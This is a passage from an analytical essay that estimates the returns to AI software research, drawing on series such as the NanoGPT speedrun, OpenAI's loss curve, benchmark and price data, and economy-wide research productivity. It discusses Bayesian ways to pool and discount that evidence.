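| NanoGPT speedrun | Time to train a small language model to a fixed error on fixed hardware | 77 records, May 2024 to March 2026 | None; only successful entries leave a trace |
| OpenAI log-perplexity | Error in predicting unseen code | 13 models since GPT-3.5 | Company staff and computing, not matched to models |
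| Stitched benchmarks | Capability on a common scale | 179 models, 1,324 scores | None |
| Inference prices | Cost of reaching a given test score | 138 prices for 93 models on the largest test | None |
| Public recipes and data sets | Training computation for a given score, at small scale | Yearly, 2019 to 2025 | Paper counts might serve |
| Four-company panel | Staff, wages, computing and its price | 27 company-years, 2014 to 2024 | Inputs only, with no efficiency measure |

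### What the output series measure

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model to a set prediction error as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The starting design had 124 million parameters. *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, an April 2026 post listed in METR's *Notes*, classifies the contest's 77 records. Over 22 months, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup that amounts to doubling the speed about every 4.4 months.

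This is the best efficiency series of the six, because the target and hardware never change and its 77 values are far more than the Jones law needs. But the growth ratio is the five doublings of efficiency divided by the number of doublings of research effort, which nobody recorded. The ratio would be 5 if effort doubled once and 1 if it doubled five times. Counting contestants wouldn't measure the effort, because much of the gain came from work done elsewhere. Record 12, for example, gained 30% mainly by switching to a newly released component of PyTorch, a standard programming library. Such shallow or moderate changes account for roughly 21-fold of the 31-fold gain.

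OpenAI's series comes from Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and covers base models, which have not yet had the later training that turns them into assistants. The measure is log-perplexity, or loss, which Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). At each point in the test text, the model gives a probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logs of these probabilities, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a later model about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

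Loss also falls when a company simply trains a larger model, so it is not a measure of efficiency. A scaling law, the usual formula for this effect, connects the two:

L = L₀ + a(AC)^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is training computation, A is efficiency, L₀ is the floor that no model can beat, and a and α are constants. Solving for A gives

ln A = −(1/α) ln(L − L₀) − ln C + constant

An analyst therefore needs C for every model, but Raschka points out that OpenAI's chart doesn't plot loss against computation. The floor also matters, because a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 implies 1.9 times as many doublings of AC if the floor is 0.6 as it does if the floor is 0.4. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki lists the unknown floor and the difficulty of comparing laboratories among the measure's drawbacks. The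 difficulty of comparing laboratories already matters for pooling, because Kaplan (2026) has published a similar curve for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

Even OpenAI's own values may not be comparable with one another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the values may not be corrected for a change in how GPT-4o and later models split text into tokens. If the new method needs 10% fewer tokens for the same code, a model as good as GPT-4 would score 1.01 instead of 0.91. That difference is larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

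Benchmark scores reflect what companies add after training the base model, but scores from different benchmarks need a common scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) builds one by giving each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope. It predicts scores with an S-shaped function of slope × (C − D). The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

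The size of a unit on the capability scale is arbitrary, since doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged. An analyst who used e^C as the efficiency measure would get a growth rate of 0.55. Ho and colleagues also relate capability to the length of the tasks that a model can complete, which grows as e^(3.69C). Using task length instead would give a growth rate of 2.0 and an r 3.7 times as high. An analyst can avoid this dependence on the measure by using the scale only to find models of equal capability, then comparing how much training computation each needed. Ho and colleagues estimated efficiency gains from their scale, and their rates were higher than those in earlier work but broadly consistent with them. The result is an average rate, so the 1,324 scores provide roughly one observation for the Jones law.

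Inference prices, the prices of running a trained model, are measured in the unit the feedback loop requires. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and October 2025. Cheaper hardware and competition between sellers explain part of this fall. To isolate the software part, they kept only models that anyone can download and run, which leaves sellers little room for a markup, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about 3-fold a year.

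Rates of decline vary widely around that average. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of knowledge and reasoning, prices fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest score band and only 1.7-fold in the lowest, before any correction for hardware or competition. If research input were the same for both, r would be 6.5 times as high in the top band. The 138 prices are also not all independent observations, because a model whose price changes appears more than once.

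Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran a controlled experiment instead. They combined publicly known training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public data sets from the same years, training models with up to 10^19 operations. Better data cut the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, and better models cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Because the recipes and data sets were public, paper counts are a better measure of the research behind this series than of the research at a secretive company. The experiment's weakness is its small scale. Patel and Han think data quality may matter less for large models, and that model research mainly helped by making larger training runs possible.

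### The inputs of AI companies

Whitfill and Wu's panel has the opposite gap, with data on inputs but none on efficiency. It can't be used to estimate r, but it is relevant to whether AI researchers could make up for a fixed stock of computers. That depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. When wages rise 1% relative to the price of computing, a company raises its ratio of computing to staff by σ%. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

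In the first specification, the estimate of σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34). The second assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the company's largest models, so it adds training computation to the regression. The estimate then falls to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

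The data are too weak to distinguish between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they set it at a third of training computation for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-scale experiments in the data, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The regression also gives each of the four companies its own constant but the same σ, which in hierarchical-model terms is complete pooling of the one parameter of interest.

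Ho and Whitfill, in their 2025 Epoch AI article, combined company inputs with an efficiency growth rate to get r itself. They took the intermediate Cobb-Douglas case, in which effective research input is K^ε L^(1−ε), with K for computing and L for staff. If growth is steady, the Jones law then requires

r = g_A / (ε g_K + (1 − ε) g_L)

OpenAI's spending on computing grew at a continuous rate of 1.3 (3.7-fold a year) and its staff at 0.85 (2.3-fold). For efficiency, they used 1.1, or 3-fold a year, from studies of language model training. In a competitive market, ε equals computing's share of the research budget, which they guessed at between 0.59 and 0.75, with 0.67 as the central value. So

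r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

With computing fixed, only labour's share of the response counts, so the figure to compare with 1 is (1 − ε)r. Here that is 0.33 × 0.96, or about 0.32.

The guess about the budget share hardly affects r, which stays between 0.93 and 0.99, but it moves the fixed-computing figure between 0.23 and 0.40. Efficiency growth matters more. At Ho's later best guess of 10-fold a year, with the inputs unchanged, r is 2.0 and the fixed-computing figure is 0.66. Efficiency would have to grow about 33-fold a year to bring the fixed-computing figure up to 1.

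Whether to multiply by 0.33 depends on how better software affects experiments. If it reduces the computing each experiment needs, the same chips can run more experiments, both inputs grow with A, and the 0.96 stands without the discount. In Whitfill and Wu's second specification, however, better algorithms raise the effective size of the largest models as much as they raise the effective computing available for research, so the number of full-scale experiments stays the same and the discount applies. Small experiments do teach researchers something about large models, so neither extreme seems likely to be exactly right.

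This again provides one growth rate to pool, covering about three years at one company. It leaves out research done elsewhere. Ho and Whitfill expect that inputs at universities grew more slowly. If so, including them would raise r.

### How correlation enters the model

AI series are more similar to one another than to linear programming, which makes a shared distribution easier to defend. But they share many causes. Residual connections, for example, spread from computer vision to language models and raised efficiency in both fields. The large models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 used Muon, a training method from the NanoGPT speedrun, so its benefits could also appear in benchmark scores and inference prices. Researchers move between these areas, which all use the same generations of chips. Some of the series also share data, since the stitched benchmarks and the price study both took scores from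 Epoch AI's collection.

Two kinds of correlation can result, and they have different effects. The true values of r may be alike because AI research has something in common that chess research lacks. That does no harm in an AI-only pool, whose centre is then simply the centre for AI. Shared errors are the problem. To include them, the two-level model gives the estimates a joint distribution:

y ~ Normal(x, S), where S_ii = s_i² and S_ij = ρ s_i s_j

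x_i ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two series. If all n series have the same standard error s, the variance of their average is

τ²/n + s²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

Without correlation, the second term would be s²/n. The series therefore average out error only as well as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent series would. For six series this effective number is 1.7 if ρ is 0.5 and 1.2 if ρ is 0.8. However many series an analyst adds, it can't exceed 1/ρ.

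Pooling helps even less when some estimates are much noisier than others. Suppose we pool the estimates of r for vision (1.44) and reinforcement learning (1.58) with the company-input estimate (0.96). The first two have log standard errors of 0.33 and 0.63. The third has none, so we assume 0.6, though Ho's interval for the growth rate alone would imply slightly more. If the errors are independent, the pooled r is 1.35, with a 90% interval from 0.88 to 2.08. If ρ is 0.5, vision gets 96% of the weight and the pooled r is 1.42, with an interval from 0.83 to 2.44. This is almost exactly the estimate for vision alone, because the errors of the two noisier series repeat most of vision's error and add noise of their own.

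Shared errors also hide the spread between domains. They push all the estimates in the same direction, so only the unshared part of the error adds to the scatter. With equal standard errors, the expected variance of the estimates around their average is τ² + (1 − ρ)s², but the usual calculation subtracts the full s². If s and ρ are both 0.5, a true τ of 0.35 would on average look like zero. The three estimates above give a τ of zero, which an analyst might mistake for agreement between independent sources.

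Rising training computation is one probable source of shared error, because some inventions save more computation in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a company that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations in 2026, when its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26, an apparent gain of 3.3-fold. If the company had tested the new methods at the 2025 scale of 10^25 operations, the old ones would have needed only 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5-fold. The 2.5-fold gain is the relevant one for a loop with fixed computing, and using it would lower r by about 24%.

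Davidson thinks the real bias is small, because companies probably measure progress every few months and computing power grows little in that time. Whatever its size, the bias would affect every series that compares models across years of rising computation. The NanoGPT speedrun, which uses fixed hardware, and Patel and Han's comparisons at a fixed computing budget largely avoid it, which is a good reason to include them in a pool despite their small scale.

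The value of ρ would mostly be a judgement, because a single number from each series isn't enough to estimate how strongly the errors in those numbers are correlated.

### Do old and new AI data belong together?

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's series, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A single average is now very sensitive to where the record ends. Starting from late 2022, the average fall is 0.022 a year if the record ends in January 2026 and about 0.05 if it ends in November 2026. If loss is used as a proxy for efficiency and research input grows steadily, less than a year of extra data would double r.

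Growth could have risen sevenfold without a change in r. In the Jones law, the growth rate at a given level of efficiency is proportional to I^λ, so the rise could have come from a sevenfold increase in research input if λ is 1, or from an increase of about 150-fold if λ is 0.39, as it was for Stockfish. Coding agents may have supplied some of that input, which staff counts would miss. An analyst who left it out would attribute its effect to a higher r.

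In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues for a less dramatic explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and the delayed work then arrived all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together. Spud's date matches the break. OpenAI could then have scaled up training in a few steps, possibly overlapping, with computing power it already had. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have been long enough for these steps. gw doesn't present this explanation as certain, only as the one that others have to improve on.

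If gw is right, some of the progress that appears in 2026 should be credited to 2024 and 2025. Splitting the record at the break would then make r too low before it and too high after it, so the average over the whole period would be a better guide. The backlog would also run out, so the loss should soon start to fall more slowly again, whereas a lasting increase in research input should keep it falling fast.

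Other AI series break at other dates. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that capabilities sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. One of its four metrics, based on a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. OpenAI's loss barely moved in those years. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Base-model loss does not capture the effects of the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models.

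The dates of acceleration also differ between companies. In a recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that the slope of OpenAI's trend on Epoch AI's capability index roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies had the same one-off gain from reasoning models at different times. The industry's frontier followed OpenAI's trend after the 2024 break, and Anthropic took the lead only after its own break, so the frontier did not double its pace twice. An acceleration in an industry-wide series can thus come from a single company.

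A calendar date is therefore a poor place to divide the pool. Splitting the data at February 2026 would let r differ between the two periods, but the later one would have only about nine months of data and no matching input data. It seems better to fit each company's whole history with a single r, count AI labour as part of research input, and allow occasional large jumps, as the Stockfish fit does. For OpenAI, that would require the training computation behind each of the 13 models and a monthly record of how much research its AI systems were doing.

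## Can economy-wide research productivity serve as a prior for AI?

The AI series lack either repeated efficiency measurements or a matching record of research. The American economy has both, going back most of a century. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) used these data to produce the best-known estimate of how fast research gets harder. With λ set to 1, it put β at about 3.1, which makes r about 0.32. If AI research had the same returns, doubling the number of researchers would raise efficiency by only 25% in the long run, and a software feedback loop would fade out.

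### How the economy-wide estimate works

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of total factor productivity (TFP) divided by the effective number of researchers. To count researchers, they divide national investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of such graduates the investment could have paid for. This investment is mostly research and development but also includes software, books and films.

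In the working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues (2017) found that the effective number of researchers had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while TFP growth had fallen by a factor of slightly less than two. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold, or 5.1% a year.

With λ = 1, the Jones law makes research productivity equal to θA^(−β), which shrinks β times as fast as A grows. Research productivity fell 5.1% a year while TFP grew about 1.5%, so β is 5.1/1.5 = 3.4 and r is 1/β = 0.29. The published version's β of 3.1 comes from the same method. Dividing the growth rate of TFP by that of research effort would give an r of 0.35. The method of Bloom and colleagues gives a lower r because it also attributes the slowdown in TFP growth to ideas getting harder to find.

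Bloom and colleagues (2018) explain in a set of slides that they set λ to 1 because economists have no consensus on its value and another choice would only rescale the trend. The choice affects r even less. If TFP growth were perfectly steady, the estimate of β would change in proportion to λ, and r would stay the same. Because growth slowed in their data, lowering λ to 0.75 reduces r from 0.29 to 0.28.

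### The aggregate or the spread across fields?

Bloom and colleagues also estimated β for individual fields, partly because aggregate data could mislead if research productivity were constant within each product line but the number of lines grew, spreading researchers more thinly. They found that research productivity fell steeply within most fields too, but β varied widely between fields. The table shows the 2017 estimates. Where a crop has two figures, the first counts only research on seeds and the second adds research on crop protection.

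| Field | Measure of output | β | r, if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | TFP | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| Computer chips | Transistors per chip | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn | Yield per acre | 7.2, 4.5 | 0.14, 0.22 |
| Soybeans | Yield per acre | 6.3, 3.8 | 0.16, 0.26 |
| Wheat | Yield per acre | 6.8, 3.7 | 0.15, 0.27 |
| Cotton | Yield per acre | 2.5, −0.9 | 0.40, undefined |
| Listed companies | Sales, market value, employment or sales per worker | 0.9 to 1.8 | 0.56 to 1.1 |

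Research productivity for chips fell by 6.8% a year, faster than in the economy as a whole, but chips have the lowest β in the table apart from cotton's negative figure. Chip density grew 35% a year, so each doubling of density made research only slightly harder. Research productivity still fell quickly because companies kept expanding their research, which kept density doubling quickly.

Bloom and colleagues report no β for medicine. They measured output by new drugs approved and years of life saved, neither of which is an exponential growth rate, so β would depend on the units. Research productivity still fell in most cases, by 3.5% a year for new drugs and by 10.1% a year for breast cancer research measured by clinical trials.

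An analyst who wants a prior for AI could use the aggregate, which is low and fairly precise, or the distribution across fields. The 2018 slides summarize the evidence with one β each for chips (0.2), seeds (4.8) and companies (1.1). The corresponding values of r are 5, 0.21 and 0.91. Their geometric mean is about 0.98, and the standard deviation of their logs is 1.6. A prior that wide has little effect, moving the vision estimate from 1.44 to 1.42.

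The distribution seems to be the better starting point for a single new field, for the same reason that the interval for r was wider for a new software domain than for the pooled mean.

But three fields give a very poor estimate of the spread, and these three are not a random sample. Bloom and colleagues also considered engines, airplane speed, lighting, solar panels and genome sequencing, but left them out because they couldn't measure the research input. The company figures mix industries and cover only companies with positive average growth in each decade.

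One argument for using the economy-wide estimate is that it includes the benefit of moving from an exhausted technology to a new one, such as from steam to electricity. Estimates for a single crop leave this out. AI research has moved between approaches in a similar way, so someone forecasting AI as a whole, rather than one field such as computer vision, might reasonably want a prior that includes such moves.

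### The 2024 re-estimate

Erdil and colleagues refitted the full Jones law, with random shocks, to the 66 yearly changes in American TFP from 1948 to 2014. The best fit had λ = 1.33 (standard error 0.82) and β = 5.42 (standard error 2.51). The ratio λ/β is 0.245, close to the 0.27 found by dividing TFP growth (1.41%) by research input growth (5.15%).

The standard error of that ratio, however, was 17.4. They calculated it by refitting the model to 100 resampled histories, and a ratio of two noisy estimates occasionally takes extreme values. In six of the 100 histories, λ was negative, which would mean more research slows progress. After they dropped those six, the median r was 0.251 with a standard error of 0.056. That is a log standard error of about 0.22, smaller than for vision and nearly as small as for chess.

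This precision depends on assuming that λ is positive, which the data only weakly support. A likelihood ratio test of λ = 0 gave a p-value of 0.13. Research input and TFP have a correlation of 0.974, so an effect of research can barely be distinguished from a law in which progress depends on A alone. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes research effort drove American TFP must believe it for independent reasons. If there are such reasons, r is fairly well determined, but otherwise 0.22 greatly understates the uncertainty.

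The output series is also uncertain, because economists infer TFP from a model of the economy rather than observe it directly. Erdil and colleagues mention two estimates of Chinese TFP growth from 1978, 3.6% a year and near zero. American figures are less disputed, but r is sensitive even to modest errors. If true TFP growth were one percentage point higher than measured, the simple ratio would be 0.47 instead of 0.27.

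Another option is to take priors on λ and β separately from the wider literature. Neves and Sequeira combined the published estimates in two meta-analyses, which Erdil and colleagues summarise. The 2018 analysis, on β, found weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas, which suggests a β well below 3. The 2020 analysis, on λ, found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort at a given time, which suggests a λ well below 1.

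These findings do not imply a low r, because r is λ divided by β, and the ratio of two small numbers can be large or small. A λ of 0.3 gives an r of 1.5 if β is 0.2 and 0.5 if β is 0.6. Separate priors on λ and β also lose information, because two separate meta-analyses don't provide the correlation between their errors. If λ and β each have a log standard deviation of 0.5, r has a log standard deviation of 0.71 when the errors are independent, but only 0.22 when their correlation is 0.9.

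The prior on λ is more useful than the prior on β, since λ does not depend on the units of output. Studies in this literature measure output by patents as well as by TFP, and a β for patents has no clear meaning for training computation. A lower λ would also meaningfully change the one-observation estimates, where the posterior for λ mostly reflected a vague prior centred on 1.

### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

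Erdil and colleagues report that Guzey and co-authors criticised the choice of research input in 2021, arguing that reasonable changes to the input measure overturn the findings, especially for computer chips. Erdil and colleagues think their own weak result for λ strengthens this criticism, since a well-chosen input should have fitted the data better.

Bloom and colleagues measured research input for chips in several ways. Research productivity fell 8-fold with a narrow definition of chip research, 18-fold in their main version, 26-fold with a broad definition and 347-fold when they counted only Intel. A prior depends on the size of the fall as well as its direction, and the implied r ranges from about 2.6 (Intel) to 7.3 (narrow).

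They also defend the general finding, with arguments that Bui (2025) summarises in slides on the published paper. Research input doubles every 10 to 15 years, so for research productivity to be constant, true growth rates would have to double that often too. Nobody has observed this, and correcting for a constant understatement of growth would not produce it. This is a good argument that β is positive, but much weaker support for a particular value of r, because correcting for a constant understatement of one percentage point would raise r by about 70%.

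In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) accept that research productivity has fallen but attribute part of the fall to a decline in researchers' average ability. They point out that the share of American workers in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the most able people went into research first, this expansion must have lowered the average. In surveys that follow the same people over time, researchers who leave for other jobs earn less than those who stay, which suggests that people on the margin of research are less able than the average researcher.

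In their model, average ability falls 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because college education expanded. This effect ends when the research share stops rising, so it should not count towards β. Removing it raises predicted long-run growth 1.85-fold. Long-run growth in the model is r times population growth, so r rises by the same factor, from 0.25 to about 0.46.

The size of this correction depends on the input series. A 49% fall over 57 years is about 1.2% a year. In an online appendix, Bloom and colleagues (2019) made a similar adjustment by assuming that the wage of a graduate of constant quality rose one percentage point a year faster than average graduate earnings. This lowered β to 2.5 (r = 0.40), a much smaller change than 1.85-fold. Whatever its size, some correction of this kind seems right for AI, since an additional copy of an AI researcher is as able as the first.

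*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) disputes the finding itself. Using Census Bureau records on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, it finds that the effect of research spending on a company's productivity rose sharply. The paper attributes the stagnation in aggregate productivity growth to innovations becoming obsolete faster as technological rivalry increased. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from patents. Patents per unit of research input have risen, and the link between a company's patents and its productivity has held fairly steady, but the part of company growth that patents don't explain has declined.

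Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since changes in the law affect how often companies file for them. But if either paper is right, the economy-wide r is low partly because of what happens to ideas after researchers find them. This would weaken the case for using it as a prior for AI software. When one laboratory's training method makes another's obsolete, the older method loses its commercial value, but the best available software still becomes more efficient.

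Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, draw on American agriculture, where the estimates of β were highest. They accept that research effort has grown, but object to defining ideas so that a constant flow of them must produce constant percentage growth. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of bushels per acre, percentage growth falls as yields rise, even when ideas are no harder to find. The Jones law would still give the right β for yields, but that β would reflect the fixed size of each gain in bushels, so there would be little reason to expect the same β in software.

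### Updating on the vision estimate

The prior is the re-estimated r of 0.25, with a log standard deviation of 0.22, and the data are the vision estimate of 1.44, with a log standard error of 0.33. Their precisions are about 20 and 9, so the prior gets 69% of the weight in the precision-weighted average of the logs. The posterior median is 0.43, with a 90% interval from 0.32 to 0.59.

This answer is hard to believe because its interval excludes both source estimates. The two estimates differ by a factor of almost 6, or 4.4 times the standard error of the difference, yet the formula returns a narrow interval between them, as it would if they agreed.

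A log standard deviation of 0.22 is also too small, because it covers only statistical error, not the difference between vision and the economy. The next table keeps the prior centred at 0.25 but widens it.

| Log standard deviation of the prior | Weight on vision data | Posterior r (90% interval) | Probability that r exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 31% | 0.43 (0.32 to 0.59) | below 0.01% |
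| 0.5 | 70% | 0.85 (0.54 to 1.33) | 27% |
| 0.64 | 79% | 1.00 (0.62 to 1.62) | 50% |
| 1 | 90% | 1.21 (0.72 to 2.03) | 73% |
| 1.6 | 96% | 1.34 (0.79 to 2.28) | 82% |

The median crosses 1 when the standard deviation is about 0.64. In general, for a prior with log mean m below zero and an estimate y above it, the crossing is at

s = e × √(−m/y)

where e is the log standard error of the estimate. No dataset supplies s. It expresses how relevant the analyst thinks the American economy is to computer vision, and reasonable people could choose 0.5 or 1. So the analyst's judgement of relevance decides which side of the threshold the answer falls on.

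A prior with a standard deviation of 0.64 is still sceptical. It gives r a 95% range of 0.07 to 0.88 and only a 1.6% chance of exceeding 1, but the vision estimate is precise enough to bring r up to 1. If the log standard error for vision is 0.57, which allows for error in the measured doubling time, r reaches 1 only when the prior's standard deviation is at least 1.11, and a prior with a standard deviation of 1 gives an r of 0.94 instead of 1.21. Ekerdt and Wu's correction lowers the standard deviation needed. With the prior centred on 0.46 and the original error for vision, 0.48 is enough.

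### Two ways to discount outside evidence

Widening the prior by hand is a crude form of a method that statisticians call the power prior. It treats the outside evidence as data and raises its likelihood to a power a between 0 and 1:

prior for r ∝ (likelihood of r given the economy-wide data)^a × (a vague starting prior)

The outside data count in full when a = 1 and not at all when a = 0. In between, a is roughly the fraction of the outside sample that the analyst keeps. This fits Erdil and colleagues' advice to start from an uninformative prior and bring in any outside reasons as evidence.

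Raising a normal likelihood to the power a multiplies its precision by a, so the log standard deviation becomes 0.22/√a. Counting the economy-wide data at half weight gives an r of about 0.58 for vision. The median reaches 1 when a is about 0.12, equivalent to treating 66 years of American data as 8. A standard deviation of 1 corresponds to an a of 0.05, or about 3 years. Stating the discount this way makes it easier to debate, but the analyst still has to choose it. The power prior also stays centred at 0.25 however small a gets, so it can't correct an outside estimate that is too low.

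The robust mixture prior allows for the possibility that the outside evidence is simply irrelevant. It works like the EXNEX design, with the economy-wide estimate in place of the pool:

x ~ Normal(ln 0.25, 0.22²) with probability w

x ~ Normal(0, 2.2²) with probability 1 − w

Here x is ln r for vision, and the second line is the same vague prior as in the EXNEX calculation. If y is the log of the vision estimate, Bayes' rule gives

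new odds = w/(1 − w) × N(y; ln 0.25, 0.22² + 0.33²) / N(y; 0, 2.2² + 0.33²)

where N(y; m, v) is the normal density at y with mean m and variance v. The economy-wide component puts its centre 4.4 standard errors from the vision estimate, so its density there is tiny. With equal starting weights, its posterior probability is about 0.04%. The posterior median for r is then 1.43, as if the analyst had never heard of the economy-wide estimate. To end with even odds, the analyst would have had to start 99.96% sure that the estimate applied.

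With the same two numbers, a prior taken at face value gives 0.43 and the mixture gives 1.43. The power prior always produces a compromise between the sources, even when they strongly disagree, whereas the mixture averages them when they roughly agree and drops the outside source when they don't.

The 0.04% shouldn't be taken too literally, because it depends on the far tail of a normal curve. Raising vision's log standard error to 0.57 increases it to 6%. Keeping vision's original error but giving the economy-wide component a log standard deviation of 1, to allow for differences between fields, increases it to 35%. The mixture therefore still requires a judgement about relevance. It also doesn't show whether the conflict arose because the economy-wide figure is irrelevant or because the vision estimate is wrong. If vision's growth ratio is inflated as much as chess's was, vision's r is about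 0.5 and most of the conflict disappears.

### Different units or different returns?

Some of the conflict may come from units, since the vision figure refers to training computation and the economy-wide figure to TFP. If efficiency in TFP-like units equals training efficiency raised to the power k, then r for vision in those units is 1.44k, which is about 0.25 when k is 0.17. The computation needed to train a vision system fell about 10,000-fold over the recorded decade. With k = 0.17, that saving would correspond to about a fivefold gain in economic productivity, which is not absurd, so the two estimates could describe the same returns.

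Returns still differ between fields even when output is measured in the same units. The 2019 appendix has estimates for two industries that use TFP as the output, as the aggregate does. With the adjusted wage series, β is 0.3 for semiconductors and between 1.6 and 2.7 for agriculture, depending on whether the input is American or global research. This gives an r of 0.37 to 0.63 for agriculture and 3.3 for semiconductors, which is about eight times the value of 0.40 for the whole economy.

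An analyst would have to convert either figure to the cost of running AI researchers before applying it to the feedback loop, and nobody has measured either conversion. The prior's standard deviation should include uncertainty about the conversion from TFP. If that conversion could be off by a factor of 1.8 in either direction (0.6 on the log scale), the standard deviation rises from 0.22 to 0.64, which is enough to put the median for vision at 1.

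The best argument for using the economy-wide evidence anyway is that AI is an unusual field. Researchers measured progress in computer vision because it was succeeding, and a field's research productivity often looks best at that stage. In the 2017 paper, the productivity of cancer research rose substantially from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it began to fall. Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some fields get easier to find at first and harder later. A long record covering many fields, most of them past their most productive years, therefore gives some protection against assuming that a good decade will continue.

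Software research differs from most of the economy in ways that should affect its returns. Testing an idea in software can take hours, while a new seed needs growing seasons and a new drug needs clinical trials. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025), who is not the Charles Jones of the Jones law, argues that AI's effect on research in any field depends on what share of the tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. These factors can differ greatly between fields such as cancer treatment and software design, so even a well-measured average might be a poor guide to either.

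Epoch AI uses the economy-wide estimates of 0.32 and 0.25 only to show that returns in software look higher than elsewhere, and does not combine them with the software data. A wide prior, with a log standard deviation of 1 or more, seems a reasonable compromise. It lowers the vision estimate noticeably without making the result for software depend mainly on 66 years of American TFP data.

### The same dispute over computing and labour

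Forecasters have already debated whether to borrow estimates from the wider economy for another parameter, the ease with which research labour can replace computing. AI data barely constrain this parameter, since Whitfill and Wu's panel is consistent with labour and computing being either substitutes or complements. In a post that Davidson quotes, Epoch AI used Oberfield and Raval's estimate from manufacturing, an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital. Epoch AI argued that complementarity this strong would stop a software feedback loop after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency.

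Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, works through what such estimates imply. The usual formula is

Y = (αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Y is the pace of software progress, L is cognitive labour, K is computing and α is the weight on labour. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), so 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If ρ is negative and K is fixed, Y has a ceiling. With α at one half and both inputs starting at 1, that ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ) times today's pace. It is about 6 times for a ρ of −0.4 and 32 times for −0.2. Economic estimates of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling anywhere between roughly 2 and 100.

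Davidson thinks these estimates provide only a weak prior for AI research. One reason to widen the prior is that the underlying studies usually cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while a feedback loop would raise it by several orders of magnitude. Other reasons would shift the prior's centre. Factory data show the effect of more workers but not of smarter or faster ones. Better algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments, so the input treated as fixed actually grows. Estimates over longer periods tend to find values of ρ closer to zero, perhaps because companies reorganise production around whatever is abundant.

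He settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, partly because a ceiling below 10 times today's pace seems implausible to him after thinking through what abundant AI labour could do and talking to AI researchers. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. He tentatively gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could deliver a 100,000-fold increase in effective training computation within a year. He thinks the economic estimates, taken at face value, would imply a much lower probability.

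A reply in the comments objects that the formula treats the two inputs symmetrically, so a negative ρ also limits what extra computing can achieve with a fixed number of researchers. By the commenter's estimate, computing for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while research labour grew by three or four. A company that had started with an abacus could have used the same formula to conclude that modern chips would make its research only a few times faster. The ceiling depends on the assumption that labour and computing happen to be in balance today, and an elasticity from manufacturing is not evidence for that assumption.

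## How much of the result comes from AI data?

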